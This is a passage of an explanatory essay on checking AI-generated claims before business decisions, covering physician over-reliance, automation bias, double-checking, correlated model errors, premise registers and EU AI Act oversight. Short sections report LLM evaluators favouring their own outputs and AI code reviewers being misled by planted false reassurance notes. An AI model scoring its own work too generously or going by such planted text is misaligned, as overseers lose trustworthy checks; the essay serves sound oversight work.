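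An AI's answer can mislead people even when they read its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions, read an AI's answer and its sources, and then revised their own answers if they wished. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

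When the AI was wrong, doctors who had the right answer gave it up more often if they thought a source supported the AI. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These are small numbers, and the doctors judged which sources were supportive, so the questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways. The Polish figure could be wrong in a way that creates the same problem. If the model had linked to a real report that valued all commercial kitchen equipment at €480 million, the analyst could have opened it, seen the number and become more certain.

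If a model gives only a link to a 200-page report, the analyst has to search the report for the figure. If the model also quoted the sentence with the figure and gave its page number and the report's definition of the market, the check would take only a minute or two. The analyst would still have to open the report, because a model can invent a quotation too.

### Asking a colleague

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka et al. (2000) found that two-person crews using an automated aid were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid failed to announce, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unannounced events. In office work, such training might make an analyst more suspicious of the €480 million figure without making anyone think of a Polish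 distributor.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of research, describes observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most checks, the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

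*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, called such checks "performative at best". Nurses lacked the time and staff to do them properly. Some also saw no point in rechecking a familiar medicine, and one said of a dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

Other evidence is more favorable. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reported that double-checking cut the risk of a missed dose by 30%. But it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Many of the reviewed studies hadn't established whether the checks were independent, so independent checking, the proper form of the method, has been tested less than its long use suggests.

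In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the original order before looking at what the first nurse prepared. The dishwasher company could do the same by asking a colleague how big the Polish market for commercial dishwashers is, without showing them the memo. If the colleague came back with €180 million, the company would discover the error. If asked to look over the memo instead, the colleague would probably correct the spelling and miss the wrong figure.

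An independent check costs more per claim, so the company would have to use it sparingly. Having a colleague look up all 20 claims would cost €300, compared with €15 for the market size alone.

### Asking another AI

A second AI costs almost nothing to consult, but it may share the first one's errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models, even those from different companies, made especially similar errors.

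A second model can still help people decide which answers to check. Suppose two models each get 10 questions out of 100 wrong, and five of those are the same questions. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the shared five, they will agree on three wrong answers. They will disagree on 12 questions, including seven of the 10 that the first model got wrong. A person who checked only those 12 would catch these seven errors with about an eighth of the work of checking all 100. Only the 60% comes from the study, and a company's questions could produce much more overlap. Answers the models agree on may still be wrong, so it makes sense to check them too when a large decision depends on them.

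A model used to check its own work can also favor it. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models gave their own summaries higher scores than people thought they deserved. Models that were better at recognizing their own writing favored it more. These were older models, but Epoch AI found a similar preference in its tests of leading models in November 2026.

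AI checkers can also accept reassurance too readily. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security flaws in code, accompanied by notes from a separate analysis program. The researchers planted false notes, some claiming that a missing safety check was present and others that an existing one was missing. A model could have disproved either kind by reading the code.

False alarms never significantly reduced the models' accuracy and often prompted a model to look for the safety check and find it. False reassurance was more harmful and lowered some models' detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The pattern held on average in a repeat test with seven more models, though a few of the models studied were not misled.

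Telling the models to be skeptical didn't reliably help. Having the model check each note in a separate step and then showing it which notes were false worked better. This raised accuracy by 12 percentage points for one model when the notes gave false reassurance. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

The sentence "the team has confirmed the market size" in a memo is the same sort of reassurance. An AI reviewer may skip it and concentrate on the claims that look doubtful. The company would probably do better to remove the reassurance, give the reviewer only the claim about market size and ask it to find a source. Unlike the code, though, the memo doesn't contain the evidence needed to disprove the claim, so the reviewer would need access to trade reports.

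### Keeping a list of premises

None of these checks helps if nobody remembers which claims still need one. A *premise register* is a short list of the claims that a plan depends on. It travels with the plan and records where each claim came from, who checked it and what would have to change if it were wrong. The dishwasher company's register might have looked like this before the budget meeting:

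| Premise | Source | Who checked it, and how | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Polish market is worth €480 million a year | An AI model's chat answer, with no document | Nobody | The €24 million sales target, the warehouse and 15 jobs |
| The company can win 5% of the market | The head of sales's estimate | The finance manager, against the company's sales record in Czechia | The €24 million sales target |
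| The company needs its own subsidiary to sell in Poland | An AI model's chat answer, which compared two options | Nobody | The €6 million budget |

A committee member reading the first row would see that a €6 million budget depended on a number nobody had looked up. The last row covers a harder problem, a missing option. The memo never stated that the company needed a subsidiary, but assumed it by comparing only two options. Writing the assumption down makes it easier for a colleague to question.

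The register would also make a late correction easier, because its last column identifies the documents that a search for "480" would miss.

The main effort is keeping the list short and up to date. Three rows might take half an hour, but a register with all 20 claims would soon become a form that people fill in without thinking. Staff could also write "internal analysis" under the source, or leave out an AI tool they weren't supposed to use, as happened at West Midlands Police. An entry that reads only "checked" could discourage the next person from looking, so it should name the document and page that the checker opened.

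Randomized trials support the habit that a register is meant to encourage. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues trained some of 116 Italian start-ups to write down the hypotheses behind their business ideas and test them. The trained start-ups performed better than the others and were more likely to switch to a different idea. A later paper combined four such trials, covering 759 firms, and found that the training also led more founders to drop their ideas. The trials tested a training course, which involves much more than a list, and the founders were examining their own ideas without a model's help.

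Researchers have also tested parts of the *stage review*, a meeting at which managers decide whether a project may continue. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin found that a failing product launch was less likely to continue if managers had committed to a stopping rule in advance, or if somebody new made the decision. For the Polish plan, such a rule might be to stop if the market is smaller than €300 million. That gives someone a reason to look up the figure, but the experiments tested whether managers would stop, not whether they would notice a false premise.

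In a *premortem*, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized the method, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. The 1989 experiment behind that claim counted the reasons people gave but didn't test whether those reasons were correct. In a 2010 study, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than other methods did, such as listing the plan's strengths and weaknesses. Lower confidence is useful only if it helps someone find the faulty part of the plan. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, participants prompted to imagine a step changing or failing found no more planted errors than those given no prompt.

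### Which claims are worth checking?

Recall that a check pays when the chance of an error × the chance of finding it × the loss avoided exceeds the cost. Suppose a claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, a check would find the error 80% of the time, and finding it would save $500,000. The check is then worth

3% × 80% × $500,000 = $12,000.

At a cost of $200, it is an obvious bargain. It would still pay if the loss were only $8,334.

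At the idea stage, though, nobody may know whether the loss would be $500,000 or nothing, because most ideas go no further. The value of the check depends heavily on how likely the company is to act on the idea:

| Chance that the company acts on the idea | Value of the check | Worth $200? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $12,000 | Yes |
| 10% | $1,200 | Yes |
| 1% | $120 | No |

An analyst can't tell in advance which row applies. If a team brainstorms 100 ideas, each with one such claim, and pursues only one, checking every claim would cost $20,000, while checking only the chosen idea's claim after the team decides would cost $200.

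Waiting has its own cost, because other people may build on the claim in the meantime. Suppose that finding the error later would mean redoing $20,000 worth of work. The expected cost of redoing it is 3% × 80% × $20,000 = $480, so a later check effectively costs $680, but only if the idea survives. Checking now is cheaper if the chance of survival is above

$200 ÷ $680 = 29%.

This calculation assumes that somebody makes the later check before the company signs anything. The Polish case went wrong because everyone assumed that somebody else had checked. The calculation also leaves out good ideas that a company drops because of a wrong claim. If the model had put the Polish market at €20 million, the company might have dropped the idea, and nobody would have had a reason to check the figure.

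When nobody can estimate the loss, people can at least ask what they would do differently if the claim were wrong. If the dishwasher market were less than half as big as claimed, the company wouldn't rent the warehouse, so somebody should look up the figure before the business case uses it. If warehouse wages were 3% higher, the plan would barely change, so checking the wage figure could wait.

### What the EU AI Act requires

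Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, which are mainly those intended for certain sensitive purposes. Companies that provide these systems must enable the people overseeing them to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

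These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The new date for stand-alone systems is December 2, 2027. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered. The date for high-risk AI built into products is August 2, 2028, according to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope.

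Most idea-stage work will remain outside Article 14 after those dates, because the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, not by how much money depends on its answers. A system for ranking job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but a general chatbot that estimates the size of the Polish dishwasher market would not, even if a company spent €6 million based on its estimate. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a decision in a sensitive area, unless they profile people.

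Even where Article 14 applies, its provision on automation bias concerns awareness of the bias. But Skitka et al. found that training people about the bias did not help them notice what the automated aid had missed.
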